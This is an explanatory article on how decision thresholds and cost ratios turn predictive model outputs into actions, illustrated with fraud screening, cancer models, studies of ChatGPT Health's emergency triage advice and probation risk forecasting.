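# From prediction to action: how decision rules are set, and who should choose what they optimise

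## How a prediction becomes an action

A predictive model uses the recorded facts of a case to estimate a probability, such as the probability that a payment is fraudulent, a tumour is malignant or a borrower will default. A person or other software must then turn that number into an action, such as a blocked payment, an operation or a refused loan. Organisations that handle many cases do this by rule. The rule may be a single cut-off, a table, a set of weights or an optimisation program, and it may come with targets for the staff who apply it. The *decision layer* is everything that turns the model's prediction into an action.

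A decision layer always optimises an *objective*, a quantity to be made as large or as small as possible. Sometimes the objective is written in a policy document, but often nobody has written it down, and an outsider can only infer it from which cases get the action. A bank that blocks payments only when fraud is more likely than not has judged how bad a missed fraud is compared with a wrongly blocked customer, even if nobody at the bank discussed it. Short calculations, most of them long established, can reveal such judgements.

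### The parts, and the people who supply them

A bank that screens card payments predicts the probability that each one is fraudulent. Its objective might be to keep its combined losses from fraud and annoyed customers low. A *constraint*, such as the number of analysts who can ring customers to check, limits what the bank can do. The rule combines the prediction, objective and constraint, for example by blocking every payment whose probability of fraud is at or above a *threshold*. The action is the block. An *override* is an analyst's decision to release a payment the rule blocked or stop one it let through.

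The model supplies only the first of these parts. Agosta and Horton (2023), in *Redeeming Data Science by Decision Modelling*, call the missing part a value model, a statement of how good or bad each outcome would be, and argue that only the two together make a model of a decision. More data will not supply a value model. A forecaster can check a forecast against the next day's weather, which arrives whatever the forecast was. Hüllermeier (2021), in *Prescriptive Machine Learning for Automated Decision Making*, points out that no such fact exists for a course of treatment, because to verify that a therapy was the best one, a doctor would have to know how the same patient would have fared under all the others. Past records show what people did and what happened next, but somebody has to add a view of what should have happened, which the records don't contain.

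Turning a prediction into an action involves three parties. The *prediction modeller* builds the model, the *decision-maker* takes the action and is expected to answer for it, and the *decision subject* is the person it affects. In the payments case, these could be a software vendor, the bank and a cardholder. Classical decision theory treated the first two as one party. Dominitz and Manski (2026) observe in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* that Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory assumes that whoever sees the data also makes the choice, whereas in practice a researcher commonly fits a model without knowing what the eventual user will care about. The modeller and the decision-maker often work for different firms, and Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz have proposed a formal division of duties between them.

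### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose first that correct actions cost nothing. Write p for the probability of fraud, C_FP for the cost of a *false positive* (blocking a legitimate payment) and C_FN for the cost of a *false negative* (letting a fraud through). If the bank blocks, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it lets the payment through, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Blocking is at least as cheap when

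(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

and collecting the terms in p gives

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. If a missed fraud is nine times as bad as a wrongly blocked payment, t is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1, and the bank should block a payment that is 90 percent likely to be honest.

Correct actions are rarely free, though. Blocking a real fraud takes staff time and may also prevent the next one; approving an honest payment earns a fee. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, therefore starts from a table with four cells, one for each combination of what the decision-maker does and what turns out to be true. With C_TP and C_TN for the costs of the two correct outcomes, the threshold becomes

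t = (C_FP − C_TN) / [(C_FP − C_TN) + (C_FN − C_TP)].

The first bracket is the harm that acting does when the event was not going to happen, and the second is the good that acting does when it was. Elkan requires both to be positive, meaning that a mistake must be worse than the corresponding correct decision. If the first bracket is zero or negative while the second is positive, the best policy is to act on everyone, and the prediction is useless. Doubling every entry in the table, or adding ten to every entry, changes no decision. The four entries affect the decision only through a single number calculated from them.

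Elkan's example is a card payment of x dollars. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, refusing an honest one costs $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole x, and approving an honest one earns 2 percent of x. With these figures, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.34 for a $20 payment, 0.15 for $100 and 0.04 for $1,000. So a bank that uses one threshold for all payments has the wrong threshold for most of them.

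The costs in all four cells must also be measured from the same baseline. Elkan found that the cost table for a widely used German credit dataset broke this rule. It charged 1 for refusing a good borrower, 5 for accepting a bad one and nothing for either correct decision. Refusing any applicant leaves the bank's cash unchanged, so both refusal cells should hold the same figure, and the forgone profit of 1 should appear as a gain in the cell for good borrowers who get a loan. The error leaves the threshold at one in six, because the difference in cost between accepting and refusing each type of borrower stays the same, but it distorts the totals and therefore any comparison between lending policies.

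The formula predates Elkan's work. Dominitz and Manski trace it to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, who derived it in 1975 for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain.

### Reading a threshold backwards

The same equation runs in reverse. Given a threshold t, the *cost ratio*, which says how many times worse a false negative is than a false positive, must be

C_FN / C_FP = (1 − t) / t.

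*Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were 20 percent or more. This threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, even if he has never thought about the ratio.

Anyone who uses a threshold of 0.5 is treating the two errors as equally bad, a ratio of 1:1. This threshold is also the default. Standard learning algorithms aim for the highest share of correct answers, and Elkan notes that this implicitly sets the threshold at 0.5. Dominitz and Manski call this cut-off a convention without a clear principle behind it. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. At two of the three, more than half of the papers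 on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy, which also gives the two errors equal weight.

Other automatic ways of choosing a threshold imply other cost ratios without stating them. Researchers sometimes pick the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is the share of sick people a test classifies correctly plus the share of healthy people it classifies correctly, minus one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows that this implicitly sets the threshold at the prevalence, the share of people who have the disease. The cost ratio then depends on how common the disease is, which doesn't affect how much harm a missed case does.

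### A thousand payments

An invented example shows how much depends on the ratio. A bank has 1,000 payments to screen. The model gives 100 of them a fraud probability of 0.5, 200 a probability of 0.2, and the remaining 700 a probability of 0.02. If those probabilities are right, the bank should expect 50 + 40 + 14 = 104 frauds.

At a cost ratio of 9:1, the threshold is 0.1 and the bank blocks the top 300. It stops 90 frauds, wrongly blocks 210 customers and misses 14 frauds. Counting a wrong block as one unit, the cost is 210 + 14 × 9 = 336. At 2:1, the threshold is one third and the bank blocks only the top 100, wrongly blocking 50 customers and missing 54 frauds. This policy costs 158, the lowest available at that ratio, but would cost 536 at 9:1.

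| Policy | False positives | False negatives | Cost at 9:1 | Cost at 2:1 | Accuracy | Net benefit at t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | 0 | 104 | 936 | 208 | 89.6% | 0 |
| Block top 100 | 50 | 54 | 536 | 158 | 89.6% | 0.044 |
| Block top 300 | 210 | 14 | 336 | 238 | 77.6% | 0.067 |
| Block everything | 896 | 0 | 896 | 896 | 10.4% | 0.004 |

Every row uses the same model. Each row is an *operating point*, the pair of error rates that results from a choice of threshold, and improving the model would not settle which row the bank should pick. Accuracy is misleading here because it ranks the cheapest policy at 9:1 well below doing nothing, and it does not distinguish doing nothing from blocking the riskiest hundred.

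A rough ratio can be enough. The bank blocks the same 300 payments at any ratio between 4:1 and 49:1, because no payment has a probability between the corresponding thresholds. Two managers who disagree about whether a missed fraud is six or thirty times as bad as a blocked customer would therefore block the same payments, but their decisions would differ if one said three and the other six.

### Net benefit and decision curves

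The last column of the table puts hits and false alarms on one scale. *Net benefit* is

TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives and N is the number of cases. The factor t/(1 − t) is the cost ratio upside down, and works like an exchange rate: at t = 0.1, nine false positives cancel one true positive. For the top 300 payments this comes to 90/1,000 − (210/1,000) × (1/9), or about 0.067. The bank does as well as if it had caught 67 frauds in every thousand payments and bothered no honest customer. Perfect foresight would score 0.104, the share of payments that are fraudulent. *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds* traces the formula to a publication by Peirce in 1884.

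*Decision curve analysis*, which dates from 2006, plots a model's net benefit across the range of thresholds a reasonable person might choose, alongside two policies that need no model, acting on everyone and acting on no one. In the payments example, the model scores 0.079 at a threshold of 0.05, against 0.057 for blocking everything. At 0.3, where it blocks only the top 100, it scores 0.029, against zero for blocking nothing. The model beats both policies at each of these points, so a bank's managers can still conclude that it is worth having even if they cannot agree on a threshold within that range. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests relabelling the net benefit axis "benefit" and the threshold axis "preference", which fairly describes what each measures.

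The usual statistical measures cannot support that conclusion. The most common one in medicine is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen case with the event a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. It depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues argue that no AUC value shows a model is useful, since usefulness depends on the consequences of its errors. *Decision curve analysis* cites a comparison of two models for prostate cancer in which the one with the higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) gave somewhat inaccurate probabilities. A clinician who knows only those two facts cannot weigh one against the other. Net benefit accounts for both, because poor ordering and inaccurate probabilities can each put people on the wrong side of the threshold.

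Van Calster and colleagues use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between an advanced operation and a conservative one. The usual recommendation is a threshold of 10 percent, which means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each one that a patient with cancer needed. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, ADNEX at that threshold flagged 414 of the cancers, missed 20, and also flagged 164 benign tumours. The net benefit was 0.44, higher than for performing the advanced operation on everyone or on no one. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5 percent, which accepts up to 19 needless operations per needed one, to 40 percent, which accepts up to 1.5. Across that whole range, ADNEX had a higher net benefit than either alternative. This supports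 using the model more strongly than any single accuracy figure could, though it doesn't settle which threshold a given hospital should adopt.

### Right formula, wrong action

The derivation assumed that p is a real probability, a property called *calibration*. If a model is calibrated, about one in five of the cases to which it gives 20 percent should turn out positive. A model can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues remark that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, yet the model would then recommend against the advanced operation even for women at extremely high risk.

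In the payments example, suppose the 200 payments marked 0.2 turn out to be fraudulent only 5 percent of the time. The order of the three groups is unchanged, and the bank still blocks all 200 payments at its threshold of 0.1. This wrongly blocks 190 customers, at a cost of 190 units. Letting the payments through would have meant 10 missed frauds, at a cost of 90 units. The bank loses the extra 100 units because it applied a correct formula to inaccurate probabilities.

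ADNEX had drifted in this way. The 894 women had 23 percent more cancers than the model predicted, so its probabilities were too low for them. Van Calster and colleagues searched for the cut-off with the lowest expected loss when a missed cancer counts as nine times as bad as a false positive. They found it at 6 percent, rather than the 10 percent the formula gives. A hospital can respond by lowering the threshold or by correcting the probabilities. Correcting the probabilities is cleaner, because the threshold then still reflects how much worse a missed cancer is than a false positive. But after the correction, accuracy and several similar scores got markedly worse even though the probabilities had improved, so a team that judged the correction by accuracy would have undone it.

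Calibration comes in degrees. The weakest kind requires only that the average prediction match the overall rate, so a model can meet it even if its predictions are too high for some people and too low for others. The strictest requires correct probabilities for every combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster and colleagues regard as practically out of reach. A decision-maker needs an intermediate degree, in which predictions near the threshold match observed rates, preferably within each large group of decision subjects as well as overall.

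A related mistake is to read a relative score as a probability. Many products return a percentile or a number of points. In the payments example, a payment in the 80th percentile of risk has a one-in-five chance of being fraudulent, so a bank that read "80" as 80 percent would be wrong by a factor of four. Some models return numbers between 0 and 1 that are also unreliable as probabilities. According to Elkan, naive Bayes classifiers, which treat each attribute of a case as independent evidence, tend to put cases in the right order but push their estimates too close to 0 or 1. He recommends finding by experiment the score that corresponds to the desired probability.

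Rebalancing has a similar effect. When an event is rare, developers often train the model on an artificial mixture of half positive and half negative cases. A payment that such a model scores at 0.5 has average risk, which for this bank is 10.4 percent. Elkan proved how to convert between the score and the actual risk, and how to rebalance the data so that a cut-off of 0.5 has the same effect as any other threshold. Elkan nevertheless recommends training on the original data and applying the threshold to the resulting probabilities, which requires neither step.

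The hardest error to spot is mistaking high risk for high benefit. The probability of an event does not show whether the action would help. Agosta and Horton give the example of sales software that scores each prospect's "propensity" to buy. Salespeople did not know what to do with a high score, which could mean that the sale would close without them or that this was the customer to work on. They could not tell which from the score, because the model contained no variable for what the salesperson does.

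In the four-cell formula, the second bracket, C_FN − C_TP, is the benefit of acting when the event is coming. If acting does no good, the bracket is zero and the threshold rises to 1, so only certainty would justify acting. Dominitz and Manski find an example in American advice on screening for colorectal cancer. After the age of 85, the harms of screening probably outweigh the benefits because the disease grows slowly, complications are a risk and people are likely to die of something else. This amounts to a threshold of 1 whatever the predicted risk. The recommendations also imply a higher threshold for people between 76 and 85 than for those between 50 and 75. A rule that screened the people at highest risk would ignore these differences between age groups.

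### When nobody knows the costs

All of this assumes that someone can specify the cost ratio. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes it as "typically subjective" and likely to differ between clinicians and between patients. Official figures are not always better justified. American guidelines on preventing breast cancer recommend considering preventive treatment when a woman's five-year risk passes about 1.7 percent, which implies a cost ratio of roughly 58:1. Dominitz and Manski found no reasoning for that threshold in the documentation. They also find it curious that the threshold does not vary with age or other illnesses.

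Flores and colleagues accept that people disagree about the treatment threshold. For breast cancer, thresholds of 1.66, 2 and 3 percent have all been proposed, so they score each model by its average loss between 1.66 and 3 percent and give no weight to thresholds that nobody proposes. The choice of interval changed which model ranked first. Over all possible thresholds, a model that they had tuned to a 2 percent cut-off came last of four, with a loss of 0.193 against about 0.155 for the others. Within the disputed range it came first, with a loss of 0.0123 against 0.0153. None of the four was good at telling future patients from the rest (their AUCs were all around 0.6), so the example is more useful for showing how to compare models than for deciding whom to treat. The method suits a modeller who has to pick a model before the decision-maker has set a threshold.

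Dominitz and Manski consider what happens when the model is also wrong. They call the joint choice of model and threshold the *prediction-threshold problem*, and judge each pairing by its *maximum regret*. Regret is the welfare lost compared with a decision-maker who knew the true probabilities, and maximum regret is the largest such loss in any state of the world the decision-maker considers possible. If the model is correct and there is plenty of data, the best thresholds reduce maximum regret to zero, however harmful each kind of error is. A modeller can then supply the probabilities and leave the thresholds to someone else. If the model has the wrong form, the two tasks can't be separated so cleanly. In one simulation with four equal groups of patients and both kinds of error equally harmful, a standard logit model had a maximum regret of 0.31 at the textbook threshold of 0.5, and moving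 the threshold to 0.6 cut it to 0.26.

Using a single threshold for everyone did more damage. When the value of treatment differed widely between the four groups, even a perfectly correct model had a maximum regret of 0.28 under the best common threshold. Choosing a treatment for each group without data gave 0.20, and group-specific thresholds gave zero. These figures are worst cases, and they include worlds in which risk varies arbitrarily between groups. When Dominitz and Manski assumed that risk never falls from one group to the next, the figure for the common threshold dropped to 0.15, and the loss from misspecified models with well-chosen thresholds was often close to zero. The relevance of these results to a real clinic therefore depends on how much its doctors already know about the pattern of risk.

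When the harm from a wrong decision is unknown, Dominitz and Manski advise estimating that too. They put welfare on a scale where 1 is a healthy patient left untreated and 0 is a sick patient left untreated. They assume that treatment neutralises the disease, so a treated patient's welfare, U, is the same whether or not the disease was present. U can still differ between patients of different ages or with different histories. The rule "treat if p exceeds 1 − U" can be rewritten as "treat if p + U exceeds 1". A patient with a 30 percent risk and a treated welfare of 0.8 scores 1.1 and should be treated. When both numbers are estimates, the decision-maker compares their sum with a cut-off that should again keep maximum regret low and need not be exactly 1. Dominitz and Manski set out this extension in algebra but do not compute how well it performs. The estimates of U would come from surveys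 of the kind health economists already run, in which people choose between hypothetical states of health, so the harm assigned to an error would depend on the answers of whoever took part.

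## Emergency triage by chatbots: an objective nobody stated

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which answers consumers' questions about symptoms and test results, on 7 January 2026. One of its stated purposes is to suggest how urgently they should see a clinician, which doctors call *triage*. Two days after the launch, a team led from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), reported that the service recommended an emergency department in fewer than half of the clear emergencies.

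A chatbot that gives such advice has a decision layer, because something in it turns an estimate of how ill the patient is into "stay at home" or "go now". The best advice depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a wasted trip to hospital. The testers' prompt gave no figure for this, and OpenAI has not disclosed the instructions it gave the service.

### The test and OpenAI's reply

The Mount Sinai team wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms and history only and one that added findings such as laboratory values and vital signs. They ran each of the 60 vignettes 16 times, for 960 responses in total, varying the patient's race and sex, whether a friend had offered an opinion on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. Three physicians set the correct answers on a four-level scale: monitor at home (A), see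 a doctor within weeks (B), see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours (C), or go to the emergency department now (D). For half the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

Of the 64 responses to clear emergencies, 33 (52 percent) advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The service was too cautious with patients who could safely have stayed at home, telling 83 of 128 to see a doctor, though it sent none to an emergency department. Where the physicians accepted both C and D, the service chose the less urgent option 73 percent of the time.

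The figure for emergencies is based on only four vignettes. They produced all 64 responses and covered two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In several of these, the service noted a warning sign but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The service missed none of the 128 emergencies in an additional test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection. One referee in the *Peer Review File* (2026) thought the two sets together made the service look better at emergencies than the paper first suggested. The referee also objected that the 960 runs were not 960 separate tests, because the variations hardly changed the answers.

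OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios." According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Health Underestimates Medical Emergencies, Study Finds* (2026), a spokesperson said that in real use, follow-up questions can change the risk assessment. Medical Economics carried a similar reply from OpenAI, which said it had built the service for multi-turn conversations and had so far opened it to only a limited number of users. The test did rule out such conversations, because the full prompt, in the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), told the service to pick one letter even if it would normally ask clarifying questions.

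### Recovering a cost ratio from behaviour

A service can miss an emergency because it fails to recognise it, or because it judges an emergency likely but its threshold for acting is too high. These failures need different fixes, but counting misses doesn't show which one occurred. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (28 July 2026), Yamin, Kelly and colleagues from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University used the Mount Sinai vignettes to try to distinguish the two.

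The researchers gave a language model a vignette and asked only for the probability that the patient needed emergency care now. In a separate query, with no memory of the first, they gave it the same vignette and asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department, yes or no. Separating the queries prevented the model from adjusting its probability to justify its advice. They repeated this for every case, then looked for the cost ratio that best explained the yes and no answers, given the model's probabilities.

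The method comes from a paper published two months earlier, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*. Economists call it *revealed preference*: inferring what someone values from what they choose. It assumes that the chooser usually takes the action with the lower expected cost, but not always. With two possible actions, the chance of a referral is

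Pr(refer) = 1 / (1 + exp[(1 − p) × C_FP − p × C_FN])

where p is the model's stated probability and the two costs are those of a needless referral and a missed emergency. A computer searches for the costs that make the observed answers most probable. Suppose it returns 3 for a needless referral and 12 for a missed emergency. At p = 0.2 both actions have an expected cost of 2.4, so the model refers half the time. At 0.3 it refers about 82 percent of the time, and at 0.1 about 18 percent. The model therefore acts as though its threshold were 0.2 and its cost ratio 4:1. Only the ratio means anything, because larger costs combined with proportionally more randomness would produce the same choices.

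This calculation shows which priorities fit the model's decisions, taking the model's probabilities at face value even when they are wrong. It does not use physicians' judgments.

### Good rankings, poor decisions

To compare the models with the physicians, Yamin and colleagues followed the original study in excluding the 384 responses for which either C or D was acceptable. That left 576 case variants, 64 of them emergencies. ChatGPT Health had caught about 48 percent of the emergencies and needlessly sent about 10 percent of the other patients to the emergency department. In all of these roughly 50 false alarms, the physicians had still wanted a doctor to see the patient, but less urgently.

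The tested version of ChatGPT Health was no longer available, so the team used GPT-5-mini, the model reported to have powered it, along with GPT-5.4 and models from DeepSeek and Anthropic. They used the AUROC (the AUC of the previous section) to measure how well each model's probabilities ranked emergencies above other cases. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The four main models, each run with a high level of reasoning, scored between 0.95 and 0.99. With no stated priority, the other model families caught 94 to 100 percent of emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12 to 28 percent.

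The deployed service's operating point was odd, as a rough calculation shows. It missed 33 emergencies and raised about 51 false alarms. A model that caught 94 percent of emergencies at a false-alarm rate of 12 percent would miss about 4 and raise about 61. Those two percentages may belong to different models, so this is only an illustration. Compared with such a model, the service missed 29 more emergencies and avoided 10 needless trips. To prefer the service's record, a person would have to consider a missed emergency at most about a third as bad as a needless trip, and it is hard to imagine a clinician defending that view.

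Yamin and colleagues conclude that an implicit preference against over-referral explains much of the under-triage, and more of it than any inability to tell urgent cases from the rest. Their results only partly support this. At the service's false-alarm rate, GPT-5-mini's probabilities should have allowed it to catch more emergencies than the service did. No single cost ratio can explain those extra misses, and the authors suggest that the service may not have followed one consistent rule.

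The team tested six models at three reasoning levels each, and all 18 configurations leaned moderately or strongly towards safety when nobody stated a priority. These included GPT-5-mini, the model behind the service, so the model did not show the preference attributed to the service when it faced a plain yes-or-no question. The difference could come from OpenAI's undisclosed instructions, the four-letter menu in the original test, or something else in the product. The team says it cannot reproduce the product and did not set out to audit it.

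The high AUROCs also come from a narrow original test. Its 576 variants are based on 36 vignettes, so the scores mainly show that the models ranked four descriptions of asthma and ketoacidosis above 32 descriptions of less urgent problems. A set of 1,248 variants adds the textbook emergencies and counts the disputed C-or-D cases as emergencies. On that set, the AUROCs of the four main models fell to between 0.88 and 0.94, which is still good.

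### Telling the model what the errors cost

If a model's priorities are the problem, one remedy might be to state better ones. Yamin and colleagues added a sentence or two to the yes-or-no question, giving the cost of each error and telling the model to minimise the expected cost. Of the seven cost ratios they used, one treated the two errors as equally bad, and the other six made one error or the other 5, 10 or 100 times as bad. For each, they worked out the ratio implied by the model's new answers and compared it with the stated one.

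GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on followed the stated ratios closely across most of the range. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models without reasoning barely responded to the ratios. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction at every reasoning level but not far enough, especially at the extremes. Stating a probability threshold instead of the costs gave similar results.

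With a ratio of 5:1 or 10:1, GPT-5-mini with reasoning caught roughly 50 percent more emergencies, with no increase in needless referrals. Lowering a threshold usually causes more false alarms, so part of this gain probably came from more consistent decisions rather than the change of priority.

Most of the models were also poorly calibrated, so one that followed a stated cost ratio exactly could still keep the wrong patients at home. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital supply the cost ratio it wants and a modest sample of cases its clinicians have reviewed. Software can then find the threshold on the model's probabilities that gives the lowest weighted error, much as a hospital could lower the threshold for the ovarian tumour model ADNEX. This can correct the decisions without correcting the probabilities, provided the model still ranks patients well and the link between its probabilities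 and outcomes stays stable.

Asking a model for its priorities is a poor way to learn them. In their May paper, Yamin and colleagues tested four model configurations on diagnosing heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children, and let them defer the decision. The models' decisions matched the costs they reported in only 24 to 58 percent of cases, depending on the model, while costs recovered from their behaviour matched 61 to 82 percent. Telling these older models what costs to use also steered them less reliably, and sometimes moved the recovered ratio in the wrong direction.

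The May paper also suggests that a language model may not fully separate prediction from objective. When the team gave the models accurate probabilities, the recovered cost ratios also shifted. Forecasts of how much the better probabilities would help had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual benefit when they assumed fixed costs, and 0.75 when they allowed for the shift. A bank that installs a better fraud model can keep its old threshold, but someone who gives a chatbot better probabilities may unintentionally change its priorities.

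### Perhaps the answer menu was to blame

A competing explanation is that the errors arise when the model turns a finished assessment into a letter. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (first circulated as "Internal representation, not clinical knowledge"), Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of three small open models as they processed the 60 Mount Sinai cases. They presented each case twice with identical clinical text, once followed by the four-letter menu and once without it. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity whether the case was an emergency.

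While the models were processing the case description, the probe's AUROC was 0.95 to 1.00, with or without the menu. When the models chose a letter, it dropped to 0.87 for the smaller Gemma, 0.84 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and 0.53, close to guessing, for Qwen3-8B. In both Gemma models, more than 91 percent of the measured influence on the choice of letter came from internal features that responded most strongly to the text of the menu.

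Lettered answer options lowered the smaller Gemma model's score from 72 percent in free text to 55 percent, but raised the larger model's from 72 to 82 percent. Reassigning the letters to different options lifted the smaller model's score to 70 percent, so the drop came largely from the original pairing of letters and answers.

On both this account and the cost-ratio account, the models can tell which cases are urgent, but the two accounts imply different fixes. If the model applies too high a threshold to a sound assessment, stating the costs should help. If the assessment fades before the model picks a letter, a better cost ratio may have little effect, and changing the answer format might help more. The evidence for fading is correlational, though, and the model may not use the information that a probe can find. When the team directly altered the format-related features in the smaller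 Gemma, at most 2 of 60 answers changed.

Larger models are sensitive to format too. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier models only the basic version of each Mount Sinai vignette. On the four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged 17 percent of the time with the original prompt. When the team rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer in prose, the rate was 50 percent. When the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with a single letter, it was 21 percent.

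All of the misses in prose were answers that the judges, which were also language models, had scored as C. Many advised the patient to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department if, say, a glucose reading was high. Across all 60 vignettes, 60 percent of the prose answers made escalation depend on something the patient had yet to check or report. This partly supports OpenAI's objection, since a single-message test ends the exchange before the patient can reply. But the result doesn't show that the full exchange would have ended well. The model also generated a new answer for each format, so the design can't fully separate a change in advice from a change in scoring.

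The asthma vignette without measurements produced misses in every format. A physician who audited the replication did not accept that an emergency visit was the only defensible answer for that patient. If the physician is right, some of the recorded misses were disagreements over priorities. Whether someone "needs emergency care" is partly a judgement about which risks are worth a trip, so the physicians who assigned the labels had already weighed missed emergencies against unnecessary visits. A model's probability of that label reflects some of that judgement, even before anyone states how much worse one error is than the other.

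Newer general-purpose chatbots still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* benchmarked chatbots on respiratory questions. Of 50 high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11.

### Teaching a model to notice that the costs are missing

The Mount Sinai prompt required a decision but didn't specify how bad each error would be. A model could point out that omission. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tried to teach six small models to do this, using the kind of model an organisation might run on its own hardware.

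They turned records from 20 public datasets into short written cases, on subjects from medicine to equipment failure. In one, an adviser must decide whether to offer support to a student who may drop out. The complete version gives the cost of unnecessary support and the cost of failing to prevent a dropout. An incomplete version replaces the sentence about unnecessary support with one of similar length saying that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. The prompt looks just as detailed, but it no longer implies a probability threshold for offering support. The correct response is to give a probability, name the missing cost and decline to choose.

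Half the test cases were complete, and the rest lacked one or both costs. When asked for a direct answer, the untrained models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in 11 to 43 percent of cases. Asking them to reason step by step or showing them a worked example helped the larger models, but none exceeded 87 percent. After training on examples with short, structured answers, the models scored between 85 and 99.7 percent.

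The trained models did less well when all the costs were present, choosing an action that contradicted their own stated probability 12 to 27 percent of the time. The team therefore split the work between two models. One checked whether all the costs were there and passed complete cases to the other, which was trained only to make the decision. For five of the six models, this arrangement got both the check and any required decision right in 88 to 99 percent of cases.

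These were yes-or-no decisions with two penalties, and the team scored whether the models' actions followed from their own probabilities, not whether those probabilities were accurate. The models also made more errors when a prompt described the payoffs in a way not covered in training, and patients rarely describe payoffs at all. Declining to choose is also risky when someone is struggling to breathe. In the triage study, Yamin and colleagues recommend that a system without stated priorities either ask for them or apply an openly declared default that favours safety.

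### Developer, hospital or patient

Of the three, only OpenAI took part in every conversation. It could have written a cost ratio into the service's instructions, or set a threshold outside the model, and published its choice. But the same figure would then apply to a user who lives beside a hospital and one who lives hours away.

A hospital could set a ratio that fits local conditions for a tool it runs itself, because it knows how crowded its emergency department is and has clinicians who can review cases. But people use ChatGPT Health at home before any hospital is involved, and Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that its errors may reach them with no clinician in between.

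The patient bears most of the harm of a missed emergency and knows how much money, time and worry a trip would involve. The test prompts used the patient's voice, and a real patient could add that nine wasted trips would be better than one missed emergency. Few people in the middle of an asthma attack would think to write that, and those who did would have little reason to consider how their visit might lengthen the wait for others. The service could instead ask patients about this trade-off, using the follow-up questions that OpenAI says are part of its normal use. The sample questions that Fraile Navarro and colleagues quote from the frontier models' prose answers are about fever and how long a symptom has lasted, not about how the patient would weigh a wasted trip against a missed emergency.

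## Police custody and pretrial release: officials price the errors

In 2005, Philadelphia's probation department asked the University of Pennsylvania to predict which of the people it supervised would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. When the researchers asked department officials to compare the two possible errors, they said that missing such a person would be about ten times worse than flagging someone harmless. The researchers built that ratio into the model. The officials had stated it in advance, whereas outsiders could only infer ChatGPT Health's ratio from the advice it gave.

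American courts that use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a set of risk scores for people awaiting trial, make the same kind of judgement after scoring. A local committee decides what should normally happen to people with each combination of scores. Officials set the objective in both cases, but it is much easier to change if they set it after scoring than if they set it before the model is trained.

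### Ten false alarms for one missed murder

The department supervised about 50,000 people on probation or parole. A typical officer had 150 to 200 cases and saw each person about once a month. The department wanted to give a small, dangerous minority closer supervision and more services, and did not intend the forecasts to send anyone back to prison. *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) reports that officials considered missing a future murderer a very serious error. False alarms troubled them much less, because the main loss would be the cost of extra services, which might be worth providing anyway. When the researchers pressed them for a number, they broadly agreed to treat one missed murderer as being as bad as ten false alarms. They were thinking mainly of the loss to the department's budget, rather than to the person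 under closer supervision.

The researchers used a *random forest*, a collection of several hundred decision trees. Each tree uses a series of questions, such as whether the person is under 23, to sort past cases into groups, and each final group is labelled with one outcome. The software builds each tree from a different random sample of cases and chooses each question from a small random selection of the available facts. To classify a new case, it runs the case through all the trees and takes a majority vote.

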